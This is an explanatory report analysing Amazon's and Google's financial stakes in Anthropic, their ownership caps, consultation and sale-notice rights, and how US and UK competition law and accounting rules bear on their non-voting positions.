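If Amazon waived the cap and converted all of its rollover notes, it would receive 1.55 billion new shares. Its holding would rise from 1.94 billion shares to 3.48 billion, and the total outstanding would rise from 13.22 billion to 14.77 billion, giving Amazon a 23.6 percent stake. At the offering price, its shares would be worth about $289 billion, compared with $161 billion for those it owns now.

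| Holder | Before conversion | After conversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 14.6% | 23.6% |
| Google | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| All other stockholders | 71.9% | 64.4% |

Every other stockholder, including Google, would keep the same number of shares, but its percentage stake would shrink by about a tenth. Amazon and Google together would own 35.6 percent.

None of this would give Amazon a vote, but it would increase the number of votes that buyers could get if Amazon sold its shares. Buyers of all 3.48 billion shares would have about 15.5 percent of the general vote, compared with about 10 percent for buyers of Amazon's current holding.

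Before the listing, the broker INDmoney combined Amazon's notes and preferred stock into one percentage. It added their values in Amazon's June filing, $97.9 billion for the notes and $92.5 billion for the preferred stock, and divided the total by Anthropic's latest valuation of $965 billion, which gave 19.7 percent. On the widest share count at the listing, Amazon's shares and notes together come to 19.2 percent. About a fifth is probably a more realistic measure of Amazon's financial interest than either 14.6 or 23.6 percent, because it includes both Amazon's notes and the shares that employees are likely to receive.

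### Google's notes and its 14.99 percent cap

Google has also lent money to Anthropic through convertible notes, including the $750 million due in September 2025. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon held all of the Anthropic notes that remained in the autumn of 2026, so none of Google's are still outstanding. Technopolis News reported that part of Google's stake came from converted notes. If Google paid the $750 million as planned, it has therefore probably become shares.

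Google may become a lender to Anthropic again. Its conditional funding promise from April 2026 is part of a note purchase agreement, which also gave Google the option, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), that it used to buy stock at the listing. If Anthropic meets the conditions and asks for the remaining $10 billion, Google will presumably receive notes in return.

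Siegler's *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake* explains how Google's 15 percent cap became known in 2025. The official court documents had the ownership figures blacked out, but Anthropic's lawyers sent *The New York Times* a version that showed them. Google then owned 14 percent, so it had room to buy new stock equal to only about 1.2 percent of the company.

The cap still exists, and Anthropic's 2026 filing gives it as 14.99 percent, according to Cape Fear Advisors. This may be the same limit as before, since a newspaper would naturally round 14.99 to 15.

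Google's remaining $10 billion would probably fit under the cap if it became shares at the offering price of $83. Google would receive another 120 million shares, for a total of 1.90 billion, or 14.2 percent of the outstanding stock (14.1 percent with the underwriters' extra shares included). Without those extra shares, Google could invest about $20 billion at $83, including the remaining $10 billion, before it reached 14.99 percent.

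This result depends on which share count the contract uses. On the accounting count, without the Public Benefit Fund's shares, the same $10 billion would take Google to 15.2 percent, slightly over the limit. On a count of about 16.1 billion shares, like the one Amazon's cap appears to use, Google would reach only 11.7 percent. It is unclear from the published accounts of Google's cap which count applies.

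Google's stake also depends on the price at which the notes convert. If the $10 billion became shares at less than about $41 each, Google would receive enough to exceed 14.99 percent of the outstanding stock. That could happen even if Anthropic's share price stays high. Google's April investment valued the company at $350 billion, which implies a price well below $41, so notes that converted on the same terms would take Google over the cap. Rijo found several conversion prices blacked out in the filed agreements, so outsiders cannot fully check whether Google would exceed it.

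Google must keep investing to stay near the cap. The shares Google held before the listing would have amounted to only 12.5 percent of the company if other investors had bought the $10 billion of stock that Google took. Employee awards and Amazon's conversions will continue to reduce Google's percentage, which also gives it more room to invest later.

### Who can lift the caps

Amazon's cap keeps it from receiving more shares than it wants. Amazon can lift the cap, so it does not protect Anthropic or its other stockholders from a larger Amazon stake. Without the cap, the listing could have converted all of the notes into stock and raised Amazon's holding to 23.6 percent at once. A company may prefer a smaller stake for reasons such as competition law and the accounting rules for large investments.

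Amazon's cap seems to work much like a blocker, a term that investors in listed American companies often ask for. A blocker stops a note from converting if the holder would end up with more than a set percentage of the stock, commonly 4.99 or 9.99 percent, which helps the investor avoid duties that apply to larger owners. The investor can often change the percentage by giving notice. Amazon's notes, however, convert into non-voting stock.

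The cap reduces dilution for other stockholders for now, but Amazon can decide when that ends. A firm limit on Amazon's stake would need a term that only Anthropic could waive, and none of the published accounts describes one.

Google's cap may be stricter than Amazon's, because the published accounts mention a right to waive only in connection with Amazon. If Google has no such right, it would need Anthropic's agreement to go above 14.99 percent. The cap would protect Anthropic from depending too heavily on an investor that also supplies its computing power and competes with it. It would also give other stockholders some protection from dilution by Google, although Anthropic could agree to a higher limit if it needed the money.

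The two caps may also differ in what they cover. The accounts of Amazon's cap describe a limit on converting notes, which would leave Amazon free to buy Class A shares on the stock exchange, though those shares would count towards its stake and leave less room for conversion. The court papers described Google's cap as a limit on how much of Anthropic it could own. If the current contract still works that way, Google would have to stop buying shares on the exchange once its total stake reached 14.99 percent.

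## No board seat or observer, but a right to be consulted

Neither Amazon nor Google has a seat on Anthropic's board, though start-ups often promise one to their largest investors, even those whose shares carry no votes. Both companies negotiated weaker rights, mainly the right to discuss important business matters with Anthropic's management.

### What directors and observers can do

Directors oversee strategy, approve budgets and fundraising, check that the company obeys the law, and decide on major corporate changes, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law.

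Anthropic has seven directors, so a director from Amazon or Google could not win a vote alone but would still have some practical power. Under Delaware law, a board can act without a meeting only if every director agrees in writing, so one director can force a discussion. Directors can also inspect company records that bear on their work, and other directors cannot easily withhold documents from them.

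Directors owe their loyalty to the company, so they do not simply represent the investor who chose them. An Amazon executive on Anthropic's board, for example, would normally have to stay out of a decision about how much computing power to buy from Google.

A board observer attends meetings without a vote and receives the board papers. Observers usually owe the company only what their contract requires, such as confidentiality. The contract often lets the company withhold papers or exclude the observer from part of a meeting to protect legal advice and trade secrets, or because the observer's employer is a competitor. Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic, so any observers they appointed would probably have missed some of the most useful discussions.

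| | Director | Board observer | Investor with only a consultation right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes on board decisions | Yes | No | No |
| Attends board meetings | Yes | Yes, except closed parts | No |
| Receives board papers | Yes | Usually | Only if the contract says so |
| Owes loyalty to the company | Yes | Usually not | No |

An investor with neither a director nor an observer also loses early warning. Boards may discuss a merger or a new funding round for weeks before announcing it, and an outsider may hear of it too late to object. A stockholder's right to inspect records rarely helps, because the board has usually decided by the time the stockholder can use that right.

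### The evidence for each company

The evidence is stronger for Google. The CMA found that Google had no right to a board seat, relying on Google's written answer to its questions. The CMA's decision does not mention observers, but according to the court papers of early 2025, Google had none. Anthropic also told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had ever worked at Google.

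The CMA made no such finding about Amazon. It publicly described two of Amazon's rights, neither of which is a right to a board seat or an observer, but blacked out the third. It closed the case because Anthropic's UK business was too small, so it never examined Amazon's influence over the board in detail.

In April 2024, when the CMA was starting its inquiry, an Amazon spokesperson told reporters that the company's investment did not give it a director or observer on Anthropic's board. This is a direct denial, but it is weaker evidence than the court papers about Google, because Amazon made it to the press while trying to avoid an investigation and has made most of its investment in Anthropic since then.

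Amazon is very unlikely to have a hidden board seat, because the Trust and the voting stockholders chose all seven directors before the listing and still elect the whole board. A list of directors would not include an observer, so the spokesperson's statement is still the best evidence on whether Amazon has one.

### What the right to be consulted involves

By the time of the CMA's decision, Google and Anthropic had revised their side letter, most recently in August 2024. The revised letter let Google both consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA removed the examples of these issues from the published decision. It also referred to a right to "address" Anthropic, which is probably one of the two rights missing from the CMA's list.

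Amazon has the same right to consult and advise. According to the CMA, it can also raise concerns with Anthropic about significant business issues. Anthropic made a further promise about the consultations, but the CMA redacted that as well. The footnotes cite numbered sections of a single document for all of Amazon's rights, so Amazon presumably had a side letter much like Google's.

The published wording closely resembles a management rights letter, a standard American contract. Venture capital funds routinely ask for one because of federal pension rules. A fund that invests pension money can avoid some strict requirements if it has a contractual right to take part in managing the companies it invests in, or to substantially influence their management.

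A typical letter lets the fund consult with and advise management on significant business issues, including the annual operating plan, and management agrees to meet the fund regularly. The fund can usually inspect the company's books. If it has no director on the board, it may also receive copies of board papers and can address the board about its concerns.

If Amazon's and Google's letters follow this model, the missing passages could cover regular meetings, operating plans or board papers. An investor that receives board papers has much of what an observer has. But companies are often reluctant to give such information to competitors, so Anthropic may have left those parts out.

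The standard form would also explain why, as the CMA found, other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar consultation rights. The CMA pointed out that these investors might not want the same things as Google. Amazon and Google each design AI chips and want Anthropic to use their own, so Anthropic's management could easily get conflicting advice from the two.

A right to be consulted obliges management to listen but not to agree. The CMA judged that the consultation rights alone were unlikely to give Google material influence, the lowest level of control that allows a UK merger review. It also did not find that Google's computing, distribution or funding agreements let Google steer Anthropic's commercial policy, for instance by requiring Google's consent to a decision.

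The CMA also reviewed a large number of internal documents to see what happened in practice. It found a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly on technical aspects of supplying computing power and selling Claude through Google's cloud. It found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests when it set its commercial policy. Anthropic told the CMA that it did not base its strategy on how it might affect its investors' own businesses.

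This is fairly good evidence about Google up to late 2024, since internal documents are harder to tailor to an investigation than answers written for a regulator. The Amazon decision contains no similar account of how Amazon used its rights. Both companies have invested far more since then, and Anthropic's management might now give their advice more weight even if the contracts have not changed.

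### Being told first about a sale

Amazon also obtained a right that could matter more than consultation. According to the CMA's summary of the Amazon decision, Anthropic had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer within a certain time.

When the CMA published the full decision on 17 October 2024, it removed this description at the companies' request for commercial confidentiality, which is no reason to doubt the earlier wording. The CMA redacted only one right completely, and according to a footnote, that right takes up five numbered paragraphs of the contract. If this is the right to first notice, the contract probably sets out a detailed procedure. The length of the period and the definition of a change of control are still secret.

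Investors sometimes negotiate a stronger term, a right of first refusal, which would have let Amazon buy Anthropic on the terms another bidder had offered. First notice only gives Amazon time to bid. Anthropic's board could reject Amazon's bid, possibly even if it was the highest, because the directors of a public benefit corporation have to consider more than the price.

The right could still slow down a sale. Suppose another technology company made a confidential offer for Anthropic and wanted an answer in two weeks, but the contract gave Amazon thirty days. Anthropic would risk a lawsuit from Amazon if it accepted the offer before the thirty days were over. The bidder would have to keep its offer open and its financing in place, and news of the talks would be more likely to leak the longer this took.

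The right to be consulted could also discourage bidders from making an offer. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and probably knows more about its business than most outsiders do, so it could outbid a company that offered too little and let one that offered too much win. A bidder that understood this might bid cautiously or demand a fee if Anthropic chose Amazon, and some would decide that preparing an offer was not worth the cost. But a serious counteroffer from Amazon could raise the price, which would benefit every stockholder.

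Amazon could benefit from the warning even if it didn't intend to bid. It might try to renegotiate its cloud contract before a new owner took over, or complain to competition authorities about the buyer. The warning would be particularly useful if the buyer was Google or Microsoft, its main competitors in cloud computing.

The CMA did not mention a similar right for Google, but it redacted enough of Google's list that one could be there.

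Since the listing, nobody can take control of Anthropic just by buying shares on the stock exchange, because the founders' company holds a majority of the general vote. A buyer would have to negotiate with the board and the founders. If Amazon's right still exists, it would therefore apply mainly to such negotiations, which Anthropic would know about from the start.

### Similar rights in other partnerships

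In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff combined or anonymised many of the details to protect trade secrets. A term the staff found in "at least one" partnership could therefore belong to any of the three.

The FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the AI developer. At least one gave the cloud company input on a subject that the staff redacted. In at least one, the developer gave advance notice of important decisions. This is a little like Amazon's right to hear first about a sale, but "important decisions" is much broader, and the staff may have been referring to Microsoft and OpenAI.

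The staff thought such rights might let a cloud company influence a developer. They added that the companies had used the rights to different extents and that the potential effect on a developer's daily operations also varied.

At least some of the five companies recognised in internal documents that a cloud company might eventually buy its AI partner, though other documents were less favourable to the idea. Early notice of a sale is more valuable to a cloud company that is considering buying the partner itself.

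Cloud companies can also learn a lot about a developer without any seat or consultation right. The FTC staff found that, depending on the partnership, they could get technical information about the developer's models and how it built them, as well as figures on its finances, customers' usage and revenue. Some agreements let the partners place engineers in each other's companies. The staff warned that a cloud company could use what it learned to develop competing products.

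This information overlaps somewhat with board papers, but it comes from the developer's operations and would not normally include what its directors had discussed. A cloud company might guess that a developer was planning a much larger model if it wanted twice as many chips for the following year, but it could not tell from such orders that the board was about to replace the chief executive.

### Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI

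Microsoft had this problem in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no director or observer, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Altman returned within days, and Microsoft then obtained a non-voting observer seat.

An observer could not have stopped the dismissal, but having one might have given Microsoft time to argue against it. Even without a seat, Microsoft had considerable influence once the news was out. It offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to accept.

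Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, after little more than seven months, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A spokesperson said that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, as the FTC staff noted, and that stakeholders would meet regularly. Microsoft's position was then similar to Amazon's and Google's at Anthropic, with access to information and discussion but no representative at board meetings.

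One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, an arrangement that US competition law restricts when the companies compete. The FTC staff did not report anything similar between Anthropic and either of its cloud partners.

### What may have changed at the listing

Investors in a private company usually lose many of their contractual rights when it goes public. Many American start-ups base their contracts on models from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body. The NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2024) covers three main kinds of right:

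- registration rights, which help investors resell their shares to the public;
- information rights, which entitle them to accounts and other reports; and
- rights of first offer, which let them buy part of any new share issue.

Information rights and rights of first offer normally end at the listing, when the company starts publishing its accounts and anyone can buy its shares. Registration rights usually last several years longer, since investors need them mainly after the listing.

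Rijo reported that Anthropic filed both an investors' rights agreement and a separate stockholders' agreement. It is unclear which rights in them ended at the listing, or whether Amazon and Google signed both. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to promise in a stockholders' agreement that it will not take certain decisions without a particular stockholder's consent, so such an agreement can give a veto even to an investor with no vote and no director. Nothing published so far suggests that Amazon or Google has such a veto.

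The consultation rights may have ended in November 2026. Management rights letters normally expire when a company goes public, and Rijo's list of the exhibits includes no side letter with either company. SEC rules generally require a company to file important contracts that will remain in force, unless they are part of its ordinary business. But Anthropic may have considered the letters too minor to file, or moved the rights into its financing agreements with Google and Amazon's cloud business, which it did file.

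The same uncertainty applies to Amazon's right to be told first about a sale. Public investors have more reason to care about this right, because it could discourage takeover bids and so reduce what a buyer would pay for their shares.

If the consultations continue, they will be more awkward than before. A listed company generally cannot give important unpublished information to selected stockholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. Stockholders who receive it usually cannot trade until it becomes public or out of date. If Anthropic consulted Amazon about a large acquisition in March 2027, for example, Amazon might have to postpone selling shares, which would also delay converting more of its notes. Amazon and Google may therefore prefer not to be consulted in months when they want to sell.

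## Why give up votes and seats: competition law and accounting

Amazon and Google were offering Anthropic billions of dollars and could probably have bargained for more than a right to be consulted. Neither has explained in any detail why it settled for that. But votes and board seats would have exposed both companies to rules on mergers, shared directors and accounting that their present terms mostly avoid.

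### Stated and inferred motives

The UK inquiries produced the nearest thing to a stated motive. The CMA noted that Amazon had consistently denied having material influence over Anthropic. In May 2024 Amazon sent the regulator a paper arguing that its minority investment did not count as a merger under UK law. Amazon clearly found the terms useful once a regulator was asking questions, though it may not have chosen them for that purpose.

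Outside observers have been more willing to suggest a motive. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) calls such stock the established structure for hyperscalers' investments in AI developers and says it has historically kept these deals out of formal merger review. Newsquawk infers this from the pattern of deals and cites no evidence from the companies. Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (2026) compares the arrangement with Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997. Microsoft, then under investigation by US antitrust officials, paid $150 million for non-voting Apple shares.

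Anthropic had its own reasons to want these terms. Its spokespeople told reporters in 2024 that independence was integral to its public mission, and an investor without votes threatens that independence less. Either side could therefore have proposed the terms.

### Notifying the authorities before a purchase

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of a large acquisition and then, usually, to wait 30 days before completing it. In 2026, this requirement can apply to purchases above $133.9 million.

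For shares, the filing duty covers only voting securities, which let the holder vote for directors now or after conversion. Class N holders can vote on some changes to Anthropic's charter, but this does not count because it is not a vote for directors. Amazon could therefore buy $5 billion of non-voting preferred stock in April 2026 without a filing, while a much smaller purchase of voting stock would normally have needed one.

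Under the rules, an investor does not have to notify anyone when buying a note that converts into voting stock, but must file before converting it if the resulting stake is large enough. Amazon's notes convert only into non-voting stock, so Amazon does not have to file before converting them either.

A Class N share becomes a voting share when Amazon or Google sells it to an outsider. The seller no longer owns it by then, but the buyer may have to file. At $83 a share, about 1.6 million shares would reach the $133.9 million filing threshold, and that is less than a thousandth of Amazon's holding. Pension funds and similar buyers could often rely on an exemption for passive investors who hold no more than 10 percent of a company's voting stock.

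Amazon and Google would find that exemption hard to use, because the authorities doubt that a competitor can be a passive investor. If either company started buying Class A shares on the stock exchange, it would probably have to file before its holding passed the threshold. The authorities could then object before it acquired a meaningful number of votes.

A purchase that nobody had to report can still be illegal, and the authorities can investigate it even years later. Without a filing, though, there is no waiting period, the authorities don't automatically receive documents, and they may first learn of the terms from news reports.

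### Buying part of a competitor

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US law on mergers, bans a company from acquiring all or part of another company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It covers non-voting shares too, but makes an exception for stock bought solely as an investment, provided that the owner does not use it "by voting or otherwise" to harm competition. Amazon and Google cannot vote their shares, which helps their case for the exception. But each also sells Anthropic computing power and resells its models, so it would be difficult to argue that they bought the shares solely as an investment.

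In guidelines published in 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department described three ways in which a minority stake can harm competition:

- The investor may influence the other company's decisions, for instance through votes or a board seat.
- The investor may compete less hard, because it earns part of its competitor's profits.
- The investor may get confidential information about a competitor.

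Non-voting shares mainly limit an investor's influence over the company. They don't change the investor's financial incentives, since a Class N share earns as much as a Class A share. Suppose a customer who brings Anthropic $100 of profit leaves Claude for Google's Gemini and brings Google the same $100. Google's 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic loses about $13 of value, so Google is still about $87 better off and keeps most of its reason to compete. With a 40 percent stake, it would gain only $60.

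If the customer had been buying Claude through Google's cloud, Google would lose its fee on the sale and perhaps some rent for computing power, in addition to the loss on its shares. Its incentive to take customers from Anthropic is therefore somewhat weaker than the size of its stake suggests.

The most relevant precedent concerns the chemical company du Pont, which bought 23 percent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and sold the carmaker paint and fabric. The government did not sue until 1949. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the stake broke section 7 because it gave du Pont an advantage over other suppliers. A lower court then proposed to let du Pont keep its shares and pass the votes on to its own stockholders. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1961 and required du Pont to sell the shares.

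Like du Pont, Amazon and Google are suppliers that own stock in a large customer, and the du Pont case shows that a court can judge a stake by its effects decades after the purchase. But du Pont had voted its shares for many years and had representatives on General Motors' board. A case against an investor that never had votes or board seats would be harder to prove.

### Sharing a director

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bans one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. Unlike section 7, it does not require proof of harm to competition. In 2009, during an FTC inquiry under this rule, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, left Apple's board, and Arthur Levinson, who sat on both boards, left Google's.

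Amazon or Google could try to avoid the ban by filling a board seat with an employee who is neither a director nor an officer of the parent company. The authorities argue that this would still be illegal, because the investor itself would be serving on the board through its deputy. The law is less clear on board observers, because section 8 does not mention them. In January 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the FTC and the Justice Department told the court that companies should not be able to evade the law by appointing an observer instead of a director.

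An exception applies if either company's competing sales are below 2 percent of its total sales. Amazon might qualify. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 alone were $201.94 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), and 2 percent of that is about $4 billion. Amazon's own Nova models probably bring in less, although a regulator could define the competing business more broadly to include other AI services. Google would find it harder to use this exception because its Gemini models compete with Claude for many of the same customers.

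Section 8 therefore explains Google's lack of a board seat better than Amazon's. But even if Amazon could legally have taken a seat, doing so would have given regulators evidence of its influence over Anthropic.

### What 20 percent of the votes would mean in the accounts

American accounting rules distinguish between investors who can significantly influence a company and those who cannot. An investor with at least 20 percent of the voting stock presumably can, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Below 20 percent the presumption is reversed, but accountants also consider whether the investor:

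- has a seat on the board;
- takes part in policy decisions;
- does a lot of business with the company;
- exchanges managers with it; or
- supplies technology on which it depends.

An investor with significant influence over a company generally has to use the equity method, which means including its share of the company's profit or loss in its own results every quarter. Microsoft uses this method for its stake in OpenAI, which reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025.

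The equity method would have been unattractive for investors in Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic recorded a $94.3 billion charge on its convertible notes in nine months, and under the equity method an investor with Google's present 13.4 percent stake would have had to report roughly $12.6 billion of that as its own loss. Amazon and Alphabet instead reported large gains.

Neither company has any votes, so the 20 percent presumption does not apply to them. But Anthropic depends on their technology and does a great deal of business with both, which could support an argument that they have significant influence. A board seat would have strengthened that argument, so both companies had an accounting reason to go without one. Neither has said that this affected its decision.

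The equity method normally applies only to common stock and to investments that closely resemble it, and preferred stock with a real priority over common stock usually does not qualify. Until the listing in November 2026, Amazon and Google therefore had two reasons not to use the equity method, the type of stock they held and their lack of influence over Anthropic. They now hold Class N common stock, so only their lack of influence remains as a reason. If Amazon converted all its notes and owned 23.6 percent of Anthropic, it would still have no votes, but its auditors might examine its other ties to the company more closely.

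### How Amazon and Alphabet recorded their gains

Amazon has valued its Anthropic notes and shares differently. It estimates the fair value of the notes every quarter and records changes outside net income. It kept the preferred stock at cost, adjusting the figure when another transaction, such as a new funding round, took place at a different price, and it included those adjustments in net income. When a note converts into stock, the gain that has built up on it also moves into net income.

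In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic, of which $12.3 billion came from revaluing its holdings after the February funding round, as Nolan reported. The other $4.5 billion presumably came from notes that converted. In the second quarter, AllMind noted, Amazon marked up its Anthropic preferred stock by another $50.5 billion. S&P Global (2026) considered Amazon's earnings of $5.75 a share that quarter inflated by the Anthropic gain and recommended operating income as a cleaner measure of how the business was doing.

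The gains then stopped in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's net income fell by 2.4 percent, to $20.69 billion, and Amazon blamed the comparison with the previous year. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon (2025) had recorded $9.5 billion of gains from Anthropic. The 2026 figures fit this explanation. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon's stakes in private companies gained $62.9 billion between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic stock. The two revaluations in the first half of the year add up to $62.8 billion, which leaves almost nothing for the third quarter.

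Amazon's estimate of the value of its Anthropic notes rose by $48.3 billion between June and September, but this increase did not affect its net income.

Amazon's results for the last quarter of 2026 could include another very large gain. Its preferred stock, which it valued at $92.5 billion in June, became about 1.64 billion shares worth $136 billion at the offering price, which would be an increase of about $44 billion. The notes that converted at the listing could add roughly $23 billion. If Amazon then values its Class N shares by the market price of Class A, each $1 change in that price will raise or lower its pre-tax profit by $1.94 billion.

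Alphabet's gains are harder to attribute. In the first quarter it reported $36.9 billion of investment gains, largely from revaluing holdings in private companies such as Anthropic, the data company Databricks and SpaceX, according to AllMind's *Google’s business did great — its investments in other businesses did even better*. In the second quarter it gained $99 billion, or $77.1 billion after tax. Fortune (2026) reported that the after-tax gain provided $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share. Most of the second-quarter gain came from Anthropic and SpaceX, but Alphabet did not say how much came from each.

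By the time of the listing, Alphabet had reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake, according to Lichtenberg. At the offering price, the Anthropic shares that Google had bought earlier were worth about $114 billion more than it had paid. Alphabet had therefore probably recorded most of its profit on those shares before Anthropic went public.

### The UK test of material influence

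The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if it brings two businesses under common ownership or control. Material influence counts as control for this purpose. An investor has it if it can influence the company's commercial policy, including its strategy and how it pursues its objectives, even if it has never done so.

An investor's influence can come from its votes. In a British company, an investor with more than 25 percent of the votes can block a special resolution, which needs a three-quarters majority, and a smaller holding may be enough if many other shareholders don't vote. The CMA also considers board seats, contracts and financial dependence, for example whether an investor could threaten to withdraw a loan if it disliked a policy. Others may follow an investor's advice because of its expertise, and a company may avoid a strategy because it expects the investor to object.

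The CMA's guidance says it may examine shareholdings of 15 percent or more. Google's cap of 14.99 percent is just below that level, which may be a coincidence. No published document connects the two, and the guidance is mainly about voting shares.

In 2024 the CMA could review a deal that gave one company influence over another only if the target had more than £70 million of annual turnover in the UK or the two companies together supplied at least 25 percent of some product or service there. The CMA had four months to act after the deal happened or its main facts became known, whichever was later.

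### The decision on Google

The CMA decided on 19 November 2024 that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. It looked at Google's position as a shareholder, its supply contracts and internal documents from both companies, and considered them together.

Google had no votes and no right to a board seat, so the CMA concentrated on less formal kinds of influence. It discounted Google's consultation rights partly because other investors had similar ones, and it discounted Google's expertise for much the same reason. Google was strong at almost every stage of developing and selling AI models, but so was Amazon, and most other shareholders were sophisticated investors or had technical knowledge of their own. The internal documents also did not suggest that Anthropic gave special weight to Google's expertise.

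On supply, the CMA thought Anthropic had arranged its contracts to avoid depending on one company. Amazon was its main cloud provider in 2023, and Google supplied some of the rest. Anthropic sold Claude directly as well as through both companies' clouds, and it kept raising money from many investors. The CMA said a supplier can have material influence even without an exclusive contract. But the internal documents recorded mostly technical contacts, and the CMA found no sign in them that Google had such influence as a supplier.

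The CMA's reasoning is convincing about control by Google alone, but less so about the combined position of the two cloud companies, because it partly relied on Amazon as a counterweight to Google. If Amazon and Google wanted the same thing, such as higher fees for selling Claude, having both as investors would give Anthropic little protection. The CMA was examining one partnership at a time and did not address this.

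### The decision on Amazon

The CMA closed the Amazon case on 27 September 2024 without deciding whether Amazon had material influence. It said it would have had to consider the investment, the computing contract, the sale of Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon's licence to use Claude in its own services, and the consultation rights. It added that such rights and agreements could contribute to material influence in some circumstances.

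The CMA stopped there because Anthropic was too small in the UK. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA could not find a product or service of which Amazon and Anthropic together supplied 25 percent. The regulator has a lot of freedom in how it defines the product or service, and it tried several definitions and asked other companies for figures.

The decision is therefore not evidence that Amazon lacks influence. Some of the reasons that cleared Google would also have helped Amazon, especially the variety of other investors. But Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider and had a right to hear first about a possible sale of the company, so the CMA would have found its case harder to decide than Google's.

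### Which UK findings still hold

Both decisions describe the partnerships as they were in 2024. The CMA said it could not review Google's partnership "in its current form".

| Finding in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Google has no votes and no right to a board seat | Still true, and the founders' company now has a majority of the general vote |
| Google's consultation rights are unlikely to give it material influence | The rights may have ended at the listing |
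| Anthropic has several suppliers of computing power | Still true, but it has promised Amazon and Google far more money |
| Anthropic has several ways to sell Claude | Still true, but cloud marketplaces provide about 44 percent of its revenue, up from 11 percent in 2023 |
| Anthropic can raise money from many investors | Stronger, since it can now sell shares to the public |
| Contact with Google is mostly technical | Unknown, because no regulator has published a newer review of internal documents |
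| Anthropic's UK turnover is below £70 million | Almost certainly out of date |

The findings about votes and funding are still largely accurate. The finding about sales channels is the most outdated, because Anthropic now earns much more of its revenue through companies that compete with it.

UK law has changed too. Since January 2025 the turnover threshold has been £100 million, which Anthropic has very probably passed. Its fees to the companies that resell Claude rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so its worldwide sales are many times larger than in 2023. Parliament also added a test for purchases by very large companies. It applies if one company supplies at least 33 percent of a product or service in the UK and has more than £350 million of turnover there, and the other has some connection with the UK. Google easily meets the first part through its search engine, and Amazon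 may meet it in cloud computing or online retail. Anthropic sells Claude in the UK, which is a sufficient connection.

If the CMA looked at Amazon again, it would therefore probably have to decide whether Amazon has material influence. It would also need a recent event to review. If the listing counted as one, the four months would end around 19 March 2027. But Amazon gained no votes at the listing, so the CMA would need another reason to think Amazon's influence had grown.

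### The US attempt to make Google sell

In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. That November the Justice Department proposed remedies that included making Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search. The department worried that Google could use such investments to control products that might one day replace its search engine. The proposal covered Google's stake in Anthropic even though that stake carried no votes.

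Anthropic objected in February 2025. Its co-founder Tom Brown argued that a forced sale would reduce the company's market value and make it harder to raise money. Anthropic also told the court that losing Google as an investor would help OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

Anthropic obviously wanted to keep a rich investor, but Brown's argument was plausible. The company was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025, so Google's 14 percent stake was worth about $8.6 billion. Anthropic's funding round that month raised $3.5 billion. A forced sale would have put stock worth more than twice that amount on the market, and investors who bought it would have had less money for new shares.

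The Justice Department dropped the demand in March 2025, saying it might have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. It instead asked the court to require Google to give advance notice of future investments in AI companies. That requirement would have alerted the authorities to deals that the ordinary filing rules do not cover, including purchases of non-voting stock.

Mehta announced his remedy in September 2025. Google kept Chrome and its stake in Anthropic, but Mehta banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine and its Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026. An appeal is unlikely to force Google to sell its Anthropic stake, since the department dropped that demand before the remedies hearing began.

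A sale of Google's shares would have been much larger by November 2026, because at the offering price they were worth more than all the stock in the public offering.

### Khan's criticism and the companies' defence

Under Lina Khan, the FTC began its inquiry into the cloud partnerships in January 2024. The following month, she was looking for evidence that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusive deals in return for their investments, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024). The inquiry ended without a lawsuit when the FTC (2025) issued a staff report in the last days of her term.

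Only one of those three suspicions applies to Anthropic, whose April 2026 agreement with Amazon combined an investment with a large commitment to cloud spending. Neither Amazon nor Google got a board seat, and Anthropic still uses several suppliers and sales channels.

Khan returned to the subject in the week of the listing, telling Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, as Lichtenberg reported. She objects to the same companies owning part of Anthropic, supplying it, selling its product and competing with it. They have all of these roles even without votes.

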